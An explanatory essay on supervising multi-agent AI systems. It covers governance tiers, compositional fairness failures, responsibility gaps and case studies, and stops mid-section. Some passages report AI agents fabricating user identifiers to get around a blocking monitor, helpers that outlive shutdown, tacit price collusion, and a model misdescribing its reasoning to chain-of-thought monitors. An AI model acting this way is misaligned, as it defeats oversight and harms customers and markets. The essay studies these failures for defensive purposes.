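# Supervising AI systems whose risks come from interactions between agents

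## What oversight means for one agent and for many

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out and using the result to choose the next one. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of program that also powers chatbots. A chatbot mainly returns text, but an agent can also search files, send emails, edit code or move money. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when their actions, messages, shared data or shared tools jointly affect an outcome.

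Overseeing agents means observing what they do, judging whether it is acceptable, being able to intervene, and being accountable for the result. A supervisor is any person or program that observes agents and can intervene. Regulators are the public authorities that enforce the law on firms. Most current practice is per-agent oversight, in which an organisation tests, authorises and monitors each agent separately. But some harms arise from interactions between agents, when every agent passes its own checks and their combined actions still produce a result that nobody would have approved.

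Methods for catching such harms are new. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" and reports emerging principles but no established standards.

### What makes an agent, and what links several

A year later, the same group wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The report describes an agent as software that works in a loop, planning, acting, observing what happened and starting again. A credit-scoring formula that turns an application into a number has no such loop, so it is a model rather than an agent, although an agent may use it as a tool.

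A program called the harness surrounds the language model, turning the model's text into actions and feeding the outcomes back to it. A supervisor can add controls to the harness, such as a pause before any payment.

A link between agents is any channel through which one affects another. Two agents that never exchange a message are still linked if one writes to a file that the other reads. Ten running copies of one design count as ten agents, since each works from its own context.

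Such systems are deliberately built less often than the marketing suggests. From conversations with insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded that few organisations deliberately connect agents across business functions. Coding tools start worker agents to handle parts of a task, and some customer-service systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist. In those hand-offs, usually only one agent is active at a time and it receives the full context with the query, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The loan process described below is somewhat more advanced than these systems.

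### The usual tools for one agent

An organisation that runs one agent usually begins overseeing it before the agent does anything. It tests the agent on tasks with known answers and on inputs that an attacker might send. A test that covers only one agent's own behaviour is a local check. The organisation also sets the agent's authority, meaning what the agent is permitted to do in a given context, as distinct from what it is able to do. For example, an agent that is able to delete a customer database might be permitted only to read one table of it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found that the developers began oversight at this stage, before typing a prompt, and did little monitoring while the agent worked.

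Once the agent is running, an output monitor checks what it produces and blocks or flags whatever breaks a rule. The monitor may be a set of fixed rules or another language model. The harness can also stop before consequential steps and wait for a person's approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action has just notified the person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes a similar point about financial transactions, emails to third parties and changes to live databases. If such an action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and someone has to be able to step in while the agent works. This often means narrowing the agent's authority, isolating it or shutting it down.

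Logs record the agent's inputs, intermediate steps and use of tools, so that a person can reconstruct what it did. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data Society, describes a case in which checking the output alone would have missed a flawed method. Researchers at a computational biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method takes an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

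Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene well only if they understand the system, can see its actions and can control its behaviour. In the products they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Their fieldwork explains how oversight breaks down, but it cannot show how often this happens.

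These tools rest on assumptions that are easy to take for granted when there is one agent: the harmful act appears in that agent's record, one organisation can stop the agent, a person can keep up with what it does, and one team or firm set it up and can fix the cause of the harm. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying assumption as one model responding to one user under stable oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea of a "human in the loop" to systems that had identifiable points where a person could intervene.

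### A loan application passes through four agents

Suppose a bank divides the work on each loan application among four agents. A document agent reads payslips and bank statements and extracts the figures. An income agent estimates the applicant's reliable monthly income. A credit agent approves or refuses the loan, and a letter agent writes to the applicant.

A self-employed courier applies for a bank loan. The document agent leaves out two deposits that it cannot classify, as its instructions require. The income agent sees irregular income for the year and picks the low end of its range. The credit agent then subtracts a safety margin because the income estimate came with an uncertainty warning. Each step is prudent, and each agent passed its tests. But together they count much the same uncertainty three times, and the bank refuses a courier who could have repaid.

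If one group of applicants has irregular earnings more often than another, the gap in approval rates between the two groups widens as well. That gap is a collective property, a property of the joint outcome over the whole lending process. No local check measures it. (Why passing every local check can still leave such a property out of bounds has a formal explanation, which comes later.)

A supervisor who searches the logs for the harmful act will not find one. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions and that only the agents taken together can account for. They separate this from two easier problems, gaps in the record and a complete record in which the decisive step is hard to spot. Better record-keeping helps with both, but the courier's refusal has no decisive step to find.

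If the income agent belongs to a data company that sells estimates to a dozen lenders, the bank can stop using it but cannot correct it, and the other lenders keep using it. Even inside one firm, shutting down an agent may not be enough. Reid and colleagues describe agents that start helpers, which keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. A supervisor therefore needs a dependency graph, a map of which agents delegate to or message others, and which share models, data or tools. Some results also outlast any shutdown, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that rollbacks can help where an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible. For example, if a courier lost a van because the loan did not come through, resetting the bank's software would not return it.

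A person cannot keep up with the messages that a system of agents can produce. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents, a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need nearly half an hour to read the log for that one answer, and sixteen such logs would fill a working day. Reviewers with long queues also tire, and come to trust the automated result or approve requests by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that current ways of building and deploying agents are themselves detrimental to effective human oversight.

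The standard remedy is to send human reviewers only the risky or unusual cases. This is sensible, but it would miss the courier because each refusal looks ordinary.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The document team, the data company and the credit team can each show that their agent did what they had specified. The person held responsible may be a loan officer who clicked "confirm" on a recommendation assembled elsewhere. Passi and Singh use the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this position. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to named roles beforehand, so that it does not depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. That settles who is accountable inside the bank, but it does not bind the data company, whose duties depend on contract and law.

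Banks had these problems long before they had agents. Departments have always passed each other's errors along, and banks responded with audit trails and a rule that nobody may both initiate and approve a large payment. Reid and colleagues accept much of this and advise organisations to extend those controls to agents, but they also name differences that the controls do not cover. Agents can spread an error faster than a person can react, copies of one design all repeat the same flaw, and the threat of dismissal does not deter software. A bank that owns all four agents can at least test the whole process, on couriers as well as salaried staff. Whether anyone can run that test depends on who governs the agents.

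### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents, and the tiers show who can act. They based the tiers on a reading of the literature and conversations with industry, so the tiers are a way of organising the problem rather than a finding about it.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The bank with four agents of its own is in this tier, and it can inspect, test, change or stop any part of the process without asking anyone. But if applicants start to use personal agents to fill in forms and answer queries, the system will include agents the bank does not control, and the bank may not realise that it has left this tier.

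Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. An agreement sets out obligations, liability and how to settle disputes, while shared infrastructure handles things such as message formats, agents' identities and monitoring. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediator such as a marketplace may set them. Organisations can act on their own agents but must rely on the shared framework to manage interactions between agents.

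In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises the limit should be $10,000, and lowers it while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. Because the seller is another organisation, the buyer cannot cancel the deal alone and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period or a rule that both agents must confirm the terms before committing would have prevented this, but the marketplace would have to provide it.

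In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties and no common authority exists. An organisation can restrict its own agents to a narrow set of actions, or let them act more freely while treating every counterparty as untrustworthy. Anything beyond that depends on voluntary cooperation, such as shared standards for proving which person or firm an agent acts for. Currently, no party has the authority to issue or revoke identities for all agents, and no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms.

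An organisation moves between tiers by choosing where to deploy an agent. The agent's abilities do not determine the tier, so the same income agent could be in any of the three.

### Distributed, federated and central supervision

An organisation might respond to harms that no single log reveals by sending every agent's records to a central monitor that could stop any agent. This has merit inside one bank, where the monitor could compare approval rates across the whole process and detect the courier problem, if someone had thought to measure it.

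Bisconti and colleagues warn that a supervising program built on the same kind of model as the agents can inherit their biases, so the agents and supervisor may miss the same cases. This is a correlated failure, in which several agents or supervisors fail together because they share a model, data or a signal. Adding more supervisors built on the same kind of model does not fix this. Bisconti and colleagues call for varied signals, more than one path of observation, and separate authority for different supervisors. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave experiments to later work.

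In distributed supervision, several supervisors, each with a partial view, are jointly responsible for a collective property. Four teams that each watch only one of the bank's agents are still practising per-agent oversight. Their work becomes distributed supervision when they also share responsibility for the approval gap, which requires them to exchange what they see and decide who intervenes.

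Such an arrangement does not need anyone at the top. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) uses a simplified example of a company with six factories, each of which dumps a pollutant into one of three lakes. Three agents each choose the lake for two factories. The protection comes from how the company divides the factories among the agents. An arrangement with what the paper calls "two-oversight" withstands one rogue agent, and one with "(k+1)-oversight" withstands k colluding agents. A bank's agents rarely see one another's moves so clearly, but the example shows that how control is divided can itself be a safeguard.

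Federated supervision is distributed supervision by separate organisations that keep their own data and authority but agree on common rules. The bank, the data company and the other lenders could each keep their files, calculate approval gaps by an agreed method, share only the resulting figures, and agree in advance who would suspend what if the combined figure passed a set limit. A central monitor would need the files and the power to switch off other firms' agents, and competing lenders have little reason to grant either. The closest arrangement Reid and colleagues describe is shared infrastructure that combines data from all participants to measure the whole population of agents.

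Their term "federated" describes the rules that bind the agents and doesn't specify who monitors them. A marketplace with many participating firms belongs to the federated tier even if supervision is central, with the operator alone monitoring all the traffic. A single bank can also distribute supervision among its departments. Open environments have no operator between the participants, so there is no obvious place for a central monitor, and a federation exists only among those who choose to join one.

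## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Per-agent oversight assumes that if every agent passes its local check, the system as a whole will have the desired collective property. A local check is a condition on one agent's behavior, meaning its output for each input it might receive. For example, a check might require that an agent never make a payment above $500. A collective property is a condition on the agents' joint result, which also depends on the links between them and on which cases reach them. One system in which every check passes and the property fails is enough to refute the assumption.

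### Two fair stages and an unfair result

Suppose a lender runs every application through a fraud screen and a credit model, and lends only to applicants who pass both. The lender tests each stage on everyone who applies. The fraud screen passes 80% of group A and 80% of group B, and the credit model passes 50% of each. Both stages therefore satisfy a local check for equal pass rates.

Out of 100 applicants in each group, the screen would stop 20 and the credit model would refuse 50, so the number of loans depends on how much those two sets overlap. In group A, the 20 people the screen stops might all be among the 50 the credit model would refuse, which leaves 50 people with loans. In group B, the screen might stop 20 people the credit model would have accepted, so 70 people are rejected at one stage or the other and only 30 get loans.

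If one stage passes a share a and the other passes a share b, the share passing both can be anywhere from max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b). With 80% and 50%, the range is 30% to 50%. The share passing both would be 40% if the two stages' decisions were statistically independent, but neither local check measures whether they are.

The overlap could differ for ordinary reasons. In group A, a history of missed payments might trigger both stages. In group B, the screen might react to foreign identity documents and so remove some recent immigrants with good incomes who would have been good borrowers.

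The lender would see the gap if it tested the credit model only on applicants who passed the screen. Eighty people from each group reach the credit model, which approves 50 in group A (62.5%) and 30 in group B (37.5%). A group's overall approval rate is the screen's pass rate multiplied by the credit model's approval rate among those who passed, so if both rates are equal across the groups, the overall rates must be equal too. But the credit team needs the screen's output to run this test, and has to repeat it whenever the screen changes. A data company that sells one credit model to a dozen lenders, each with its own screen, has to run a separate test for each lender.

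In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied this problem for classifiers, programs that sort people into outcomes. Under their main definition of fairness, two people who are similar for the purpose at hand must have similar chances of a good outcome. They proved that when two tasks compete for the same person, except in trivial cases, there are always classifiers that are fair separately but unfair together. For example, suppose a job advertiser and a grocer compete for one slot on a web page, and the grocer wins whenever both bid. The job advertiser bids on two equally qualified people with the same probability, 50%. The grocer bids on one of them, a new parent, 80% of the time and on the other 20% of the time. The parent then sees the job advertisement 10% of the time, while the other person sees it 40% of the time.

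Dwork and Ilvento add that testing the parts alone cannot show that the whole is unfair either. If the lender's fraud screen passed 80% of group A and only 60% of group B, it would fail its equal-rates check. But if the credit model would have refused everyone the screen stopped, both groups would still end up with 50% approved.

The result also depends on which collective property is tested. In an example adapted from theirs, a lender approves half of group A with certainty and the other half with a probability of 50%, and approves everyone in group B with a probability of 75%. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two such lenders, 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B can expect at least one offer. The groups now differ, although individuals' chances are closer together than before. Whoever tests the whole process therefore has to decide beforehand whether to measure the gap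 between groups or the differences between individuals.

### ARIA and its six types of failure

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the Spanish banking group Santander's AI Lab, proposes ARIA, a reference architecture that sets out the functions a bank would need to govern its agents both individually and as a population. These functions are setting rules for joint outcomes, monitoring the population, limiting each agent's authority, containing agents while they run, revising the rules after incidents, and giving human overseers regular practice.

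ARIA is a research proposal that nobody has validated in production, and its publication doesn't show that Santander uses such a system. Its support is a formal counterexample about applicants with sparse credit records and two simulations whose agents are simple formulas, not language models. The counterexample proves that a population can fail even when every local check passes, but it cannot show how often real populations do. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues expect ARIA to reduce collective violations only if all significant actions pass through a control point and the bank can both measure the property it cares about and respond before the harm is done. They also acknowledge that a bank testing its own architecture has an incentive to find that it works.

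They distinguish six types of failure because each calls for different controls. The lending example above is an outcome failure, in which acceptable parts add up to an unacceptable total. This can happen even if the parts never respond to one another.

In an interaction-induced failure, the agents respond to one another, which changes what each has reason to do. For example, two pricing agents that each pursue their own firm's profit might find that whenever one cuts its price, the other does too, and settle on high prices without being told to collude.

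Shared-environment coupling occurs when agents respond to the same signal, even if they have no contact with each other. For example, several lenders' agents might all stop lending in one region because the same house-price index fell. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* summarises a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems that includes a scenario about an electricity grid. Agents at every level, from the household to cross-border trade, act on market signals, and their combined behaviour affects prices and grid stability.

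Cross-agent information effects occur when information in shared memory or messages changes what another agent does. For example, a customer-service agent might record that a customer is ill so that others treat her considerately. A credit agent might then read the note and lower its estimate of her income, even though the service agent was allowed to write the note and the credit agent was allowed to read it.

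A control-plane failure occurs when valid permissions combine to allow an act that nobody authorised. Suppose a records agent may update suppliers' bank details, and a payments agent may pay approved invoices to whatever account is on file. Neither agent alone can send money to an account of its choosing. But if someone uses a forged email to get the records agent to change an account number, the payments agent will send the next payment to the forger. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that the smallest such case involves three capabilities. Here they are changing the bank details, paying an invoice and diverting money, which requires the other two. The pattern cannot arise in a graph that links capabilities only in pairs, so a supervisor who maps permissions that way will miss it. The usual rule that nobody may both initiate and approve a payment helps only if the payments agent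 verifies the new details independently.

The remaining type is an accountability failure, in which no component or owner can explain or answer for the joint outcome. The courier's refusal in the previous section is an example. It is also an outcome failure, because such refusals widen the approval gap between groups.

### How hard it is to check for responsibility gaps

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that exhaustive verification cannot replace governance. They cite a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025). In that paper's model, agents act once each in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome if, at its turn, it could have guaranteed an acceptable outcome whatever the later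 agents did. A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no agent is responsible in this sense.

In their example, a death-row prisoner can be spared only if both a clemency board and the state governor agree. The board acts first and refuses, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Neither the board nor the governor is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed his survival. The governor might have refused even if the board had agreed, and the governor had no power to overrule the board.

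The lender's two stages have the same structure. If the fraud screen wrongly stops an honest applicant, the application never reaches the credit model, and the screen could not have guaranteed the loan by itself. Most people would still blame the screen. Jiang and Naumov mention another definition, under which an agent is responsible if its action made the outcome certain, but their result applies only to the narrower definition.

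Showing that a process has no gaps means showing that, for every bad outcome, some agent had an action that would have prevented it, whatever the later agents did. This claim has three layers: "for every", "some", and "whatever". Problems of this form make up the class Π3, and "Π3-complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in that class. No method can solve it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and most computer scientists doubt that.

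The result therefore all but rules out a fast method for checking whether any given decision process, written as a compact formula, is free of gaps. The problem is this hard even with three agents, because each may have an enormous number of possible actions.

A bank can still check a small process despite this result. Four agents that can each approve, refuse or refer a case produce 81 combinations, which a computer can go through in an instant. Twenty such agents produce about 3.5 billion, and for agents that write free text, nobody can list the possible actions. Jiang and Naumov note that a check is quick relative to the size of a decision tree that sets out every course of events, but the tree can be too large to write down. The result also doesn't apply to measuring an approval gap, which only takes counting.

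A bank can also design a process to have no gaps instead of searching for them. Jiang and Naumov conclude that such processes exist "in abundance", though finding them takes ingenuity. For a related class of processes, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), by Naumov and Tao, proves that a process has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a process, on every course of events, some agent at some point has the power to settle the outcome either way. An appeals officer who reviews every application and can grant or refuse any loan would meet this condition. The officer would still meet it while confirming hundreds of decisions a day, because the theorem concerns the power to decide and not the time or information needed to use it.

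Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, find a broader limit for agents that can write and run code. No algorithm can determine, for every such agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. If memory and running time are capped, an algorithm can determine this in principle, but it may take impractically long. They also report that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group. These results also describe the worst case. Franco and Gershenson discuss weaker claims that an organisation might settle for, such as a low probability of a dangerous action on the inputs it expects. Such a claim is of little use against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

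### When safety does compose

Some collective properties do follow from local checks. If ten purchasing agents may each spend at most $1,000 a day, together they can spend at most $10,000 a day. In the lending example, equal pass rates at each stage also limit the final gap in approval rates, which cannot exceed the share of applicants that the more lenient stage refuses. That stage refused 20%, so the approval rates could differ by up to 20 percentage points. With a fraud screen that stopped only 2% of each group, they could differ by at most two percentage points.

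Software engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to check properties that depend on how the parts of a system fit together. They give each part a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. They then check that each part meets its contract, and that the other parts' guarantees or known facts about the environment support every assumption. If both checks succeed, the guarantees hold for the whole system, without anyone having to examine every combination of states. Contracts can be circular, though, and if two parts each guarantee correct behavior only while the other behaves correctly, both can fail without violating their contracts. The usual fix is to have each part rely only on what the other has done so far, and to require that both start correctly.

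*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) applies this reasoning to ordinary program code. Each function has a contract, and a conventional checking program searches for runs that break it. If a reported failure depends on conditions that could not occur, the system refines the contract and passes the change on to connected functions. The method found confirmed bugs in real device drivers, although its proofs cover runs only up to a set bound.

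Contracts can also cover agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A monitor tracks the agent's tool use and checks the contract during the run.

The lender could write a similar contract for its credit model, stating that approval rates for the two groups differ by at most two percentage points, assuming that applicants come through the current fraud screen. The model in the example would fail this test before the lender started using it. A new version of the screen would invalidate the assumption, so the lender would have to test the credit model again.

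### Why open-ended language makes assumptions hard to state

A refund limit is a number, so a program can compare it with the refund. Such checks are much harder to write when agents communicate in ordinary sentences. In the courier's case, the credit agent assumed, without saying so, that nobody had already allowed for the uncertainty. A form could include a field recording whether anyone had. In free text, the income agent might write "income irregular" or "treat with caution", and a reader could not tell from either whether the estimate was already a low one.

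An engineer also cannot list in advance every message an agent might receive. A message can raise a new subject or include an instruction. A small change in wording may also change the agent's response, so a test with one phrasing is weak evidence of how the agent will respond to another.

Writing the contract in a formal language is difficult too. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They gave this figure their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single benchmark. In several other studies, more than 90% of translations into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, were grammatically correct. But a grammatically correct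 contract can still state the wrong requirement, which a monitor would then enforce.

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent may meet a guarantee only most of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues for contracts that state probabilities. These contracts can be combined, but their allowed failure rates add up. If a process relies on twenty guarantees that each hold in 99% of cases, at least one could fail in as many as 20% of cases.

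Dantas and colleagues found no general framework for verifying multi-agent systems part by part, and they list contracts between agents and rules for their messages among the open problems. Only one of the seven verification and enforcement systems they compared addressed multi-agent risks, and it did so only partially.

Meanwhile, developers can use weaker safeguards than proof. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that checks negotiating agents' messages against fixed rules as the agents send them, without trying to prove anything about all possible negotiations. For example, a rule might block any offer above the buyer's limit. Developers can also make agents exchange forms instead of prose, at least for the facts that other agents rely on. Forms make assumptions easier to state but give up some of the flexibility that was the reason for using language models.

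### What better agents and better tests can fix

Improving individual agents can still help. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most organisational risks from agents came from insufficient capability, not from sophisticated deception. If that is right, better agents should remove many joint failures, because they would pass on fewer errors. In a chain of four agents that each handle 95% of cases correctly and err independently, about 81% of cases finish without an error. If each agent handles 99% correctly, the figure is about 96%. A more capable income agent might also notice that the courier's deposits were missing and ask about them before choosing a low estimate.

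Better tests of individual components also help. For example, testing the credit model alone on applicants who have passed the fraud screen exposes the gap. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call assurance of single models incomplete rather than useless, and ARIA presupposes that a bank already governs each agent.

Fair parts can also be combined into a fair whole. Dwork and Ilvento describe a simple remedy for the competing advertisers, in which the website randomly picks one advertiser for each person and runs only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each job-seeker in the example would see the job advertisement 25% of the time. Neither classifier has to change, although the website may show fewer advertisements overall.

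Stricter checks on single actions are a less certain remedy. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. A monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked the legitimate route, the agents made up user identifiers to get around the block, and often got stuck repeating failed attempts. The study used two open-weight models, so more capable agents might do better, and nobody has replicated its figures.

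Greater accuracy would not necessarily close the lender's gap either. Even a perfect fraud screen could leave approval rates at 50% and 30% if the fraudsters in group B had good credit records and those in group A did not. Each stage would then be right about every applicant, but someone responsible for the whole process would still have to judge whether the difference was acceptable.

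## Failures that checks on single agents missed

The lender with two fair stages is a made-up example, so it shows only that joint failures are possible. Field evidence that they occur comes from petrol prices in Germany, and laboratory evidence comes from experiments in which language models set prices or agree on names. Two individual incidents also provide evidence, a stock market crash in 2010 and an attack by AI agents on another company in July 2026. In each case, interaction might not explain the harm. One agent might have had a fault that an ordinary test, log or barrier would have caught, or many agents might have made the same mistake without affecting one another.

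### Petrol prices in Germany

The two pricing agents in the previous section kept their prices high because each matched the other's cuts, so undercutting won few customers. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers never communicate.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that set prices using Q-learning, in which a program tries out actions, keeps a running score of how well each one works, and comes to favour those with high scores. The sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any seller that undercut. But the programs could take a long time to train, and nobody knew whether the same thing would happen in a real market.

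*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) examines how pricing software affected competition among German petrol stations, where the software became widely available in 2017. German stations have to report price changes in real time, so prices were available for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

No public record shows which stations use the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large those changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

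Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a station whose head office pays for the software may get it for reasons unrelated to its local market. They then measured the effect of adoption on margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price.

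| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters | up 0.8 cents a litre (about 9%) |
| No competitor in the same postcode | no significant change |
| Competitors in the same postcode | up 0.9 cents a litre |
| One of two stations in a market | no change across the market |
| Both stations in a market | up 3.2 cents a litre (about 38%) across the market |

The figures vary between versions of the study. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarised a revision that used four habits to identify adopters and found fewer of them, about 20% of stations. The estimated rise in margins was roughly 15% overall and almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where every station adopted. The pattern by number of adopters did not change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in the published version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*,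 report that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

A supervisor watching one station's software would see it promptly match a rival's price cuts, which looks like healthy competition. The problem shows up only in data on the whole market over time. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Around then, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

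The stations without competitors provide the best evidence that interaction caused the rise in margins. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, margins at these stations should have risen too, but they did not. Their highest prices fell, so the software may have helped some of their customers.

The inference has weak points, though. The researchers had to guess who the adopters were, and their method fails if brands introduced the software along with some other change that raised margins. Two neighbouring stations might also have bought the same product, and the vendor's software could then have coordinated their prices centrally. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software, partly to distinguish these possibilities. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any vendor or petrol brand.

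Isolating the programs would not have helped, since the prices are public, but a better test might have. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities run pricing programs in simulated markets beforehand and flag any that punish price cuts. A test against a human price-setter could easily find nothing, because nothing changed in markets with only one adopter. The tester would need to run similar software on both sides for long enough that it could learn. One firm could do this, but it would be testing a small market rather than a single program.

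### Pricing agents built on language models

A language model can set prices from written instructions, without a long training period in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language model agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose above that level.

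Supervisors can try to detect collusion by reading an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Lee and Park (*Faithful yet Collusive*, 2026) tested this approach with nine models in simulated markets of two and three sellers. They checked whether each model was truthful about its intention to cooperate and whether its written reasoning matched what actually drove its prices. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intention accurately but misdescribed how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched what drove its prices still kept them above the competitive level in both markets.

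Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. It would still have helped with the most collusive model, whose reasoning included a stated wish to cooperate. That is a good reason to look at the market. For the other model, the warning sign was the price, and a supervisor can only tell that a price is too high by comparing it with the price competition would have produced.

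How far these results apply to real markets is uncertain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies have used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Firms in a real market may use different models, instructions and data. The paper therefore varies such factors one at a time, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets that mix different models. If collusion depends on how similar the sellers are, the same agent could be harmless in one market and harmful in another, and testing that agent alone would not show which markets it would harm.

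### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within one afternoon. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings that September in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Regulators traced the crash to an investment firm's program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' finding quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

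Among the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. With few other buyers around, these programs began passing the same contracts back and forth, so volume soared although hardly anyone wanted to own the contracts. In 14 seconds the programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

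The selling program based its selling rate on trading volume, so this trading could speed it up. Suppose the rest of the market trades 40,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of that, or 3,600. If each of those contracts changes hands five times within the minute, total volume rises to 58,000 and the program sells 5,220 in the next minute. The program's sales would level off at about 6,500 a minute, nearly twice the starting rate. If each contract changed hands more than 11 times a minute, the program's sales would keep growing until it had sold everything.

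During the flash crash, a supervisor of the program selling E-Mini futures would have seen it sell the share of volume its owner had chosen. A supervisor of one high-frequency trader would have seen many quick trades and a small holding, which is how such a firm normally limits its risk. The circular trading among these firms was visible only in the combined record of their trades, and that record covered only one market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread a fall of about 3% from the futures market to the stock market. An automatic five-second pause in E-Mini trading then gave buyers time to return.

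An ordinary local check on the selling program, such as a minimum price or a limit on speed, could have prevented much of this, but the program had neither. When the same firm had sold a similar quantity before, it took price and time into account and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, whereas the sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

The crash also had other causes. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and an existing shortage of buyers. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the official explanation, including the importance of the circular trading. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over large sell orders that he had intended to cancel, and alleged that they had contributed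 to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. A supervisor could find this misconduct in Sarao's record alone.

The feedback between programs is still a good explanation of why the fall was so fast. But nobody can rerun the day with a more careful selling program, so how much of the fall the original one caused is a matter of judgement.

### A group bias that single models did not show

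Researchers can repeat an experiment with language models, which they cannot do with a market crash. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of agents play a naming game. In each round, the researchers paired agents at random and asked both to choose a name from the same list. The two scored points if their choices matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent saw only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

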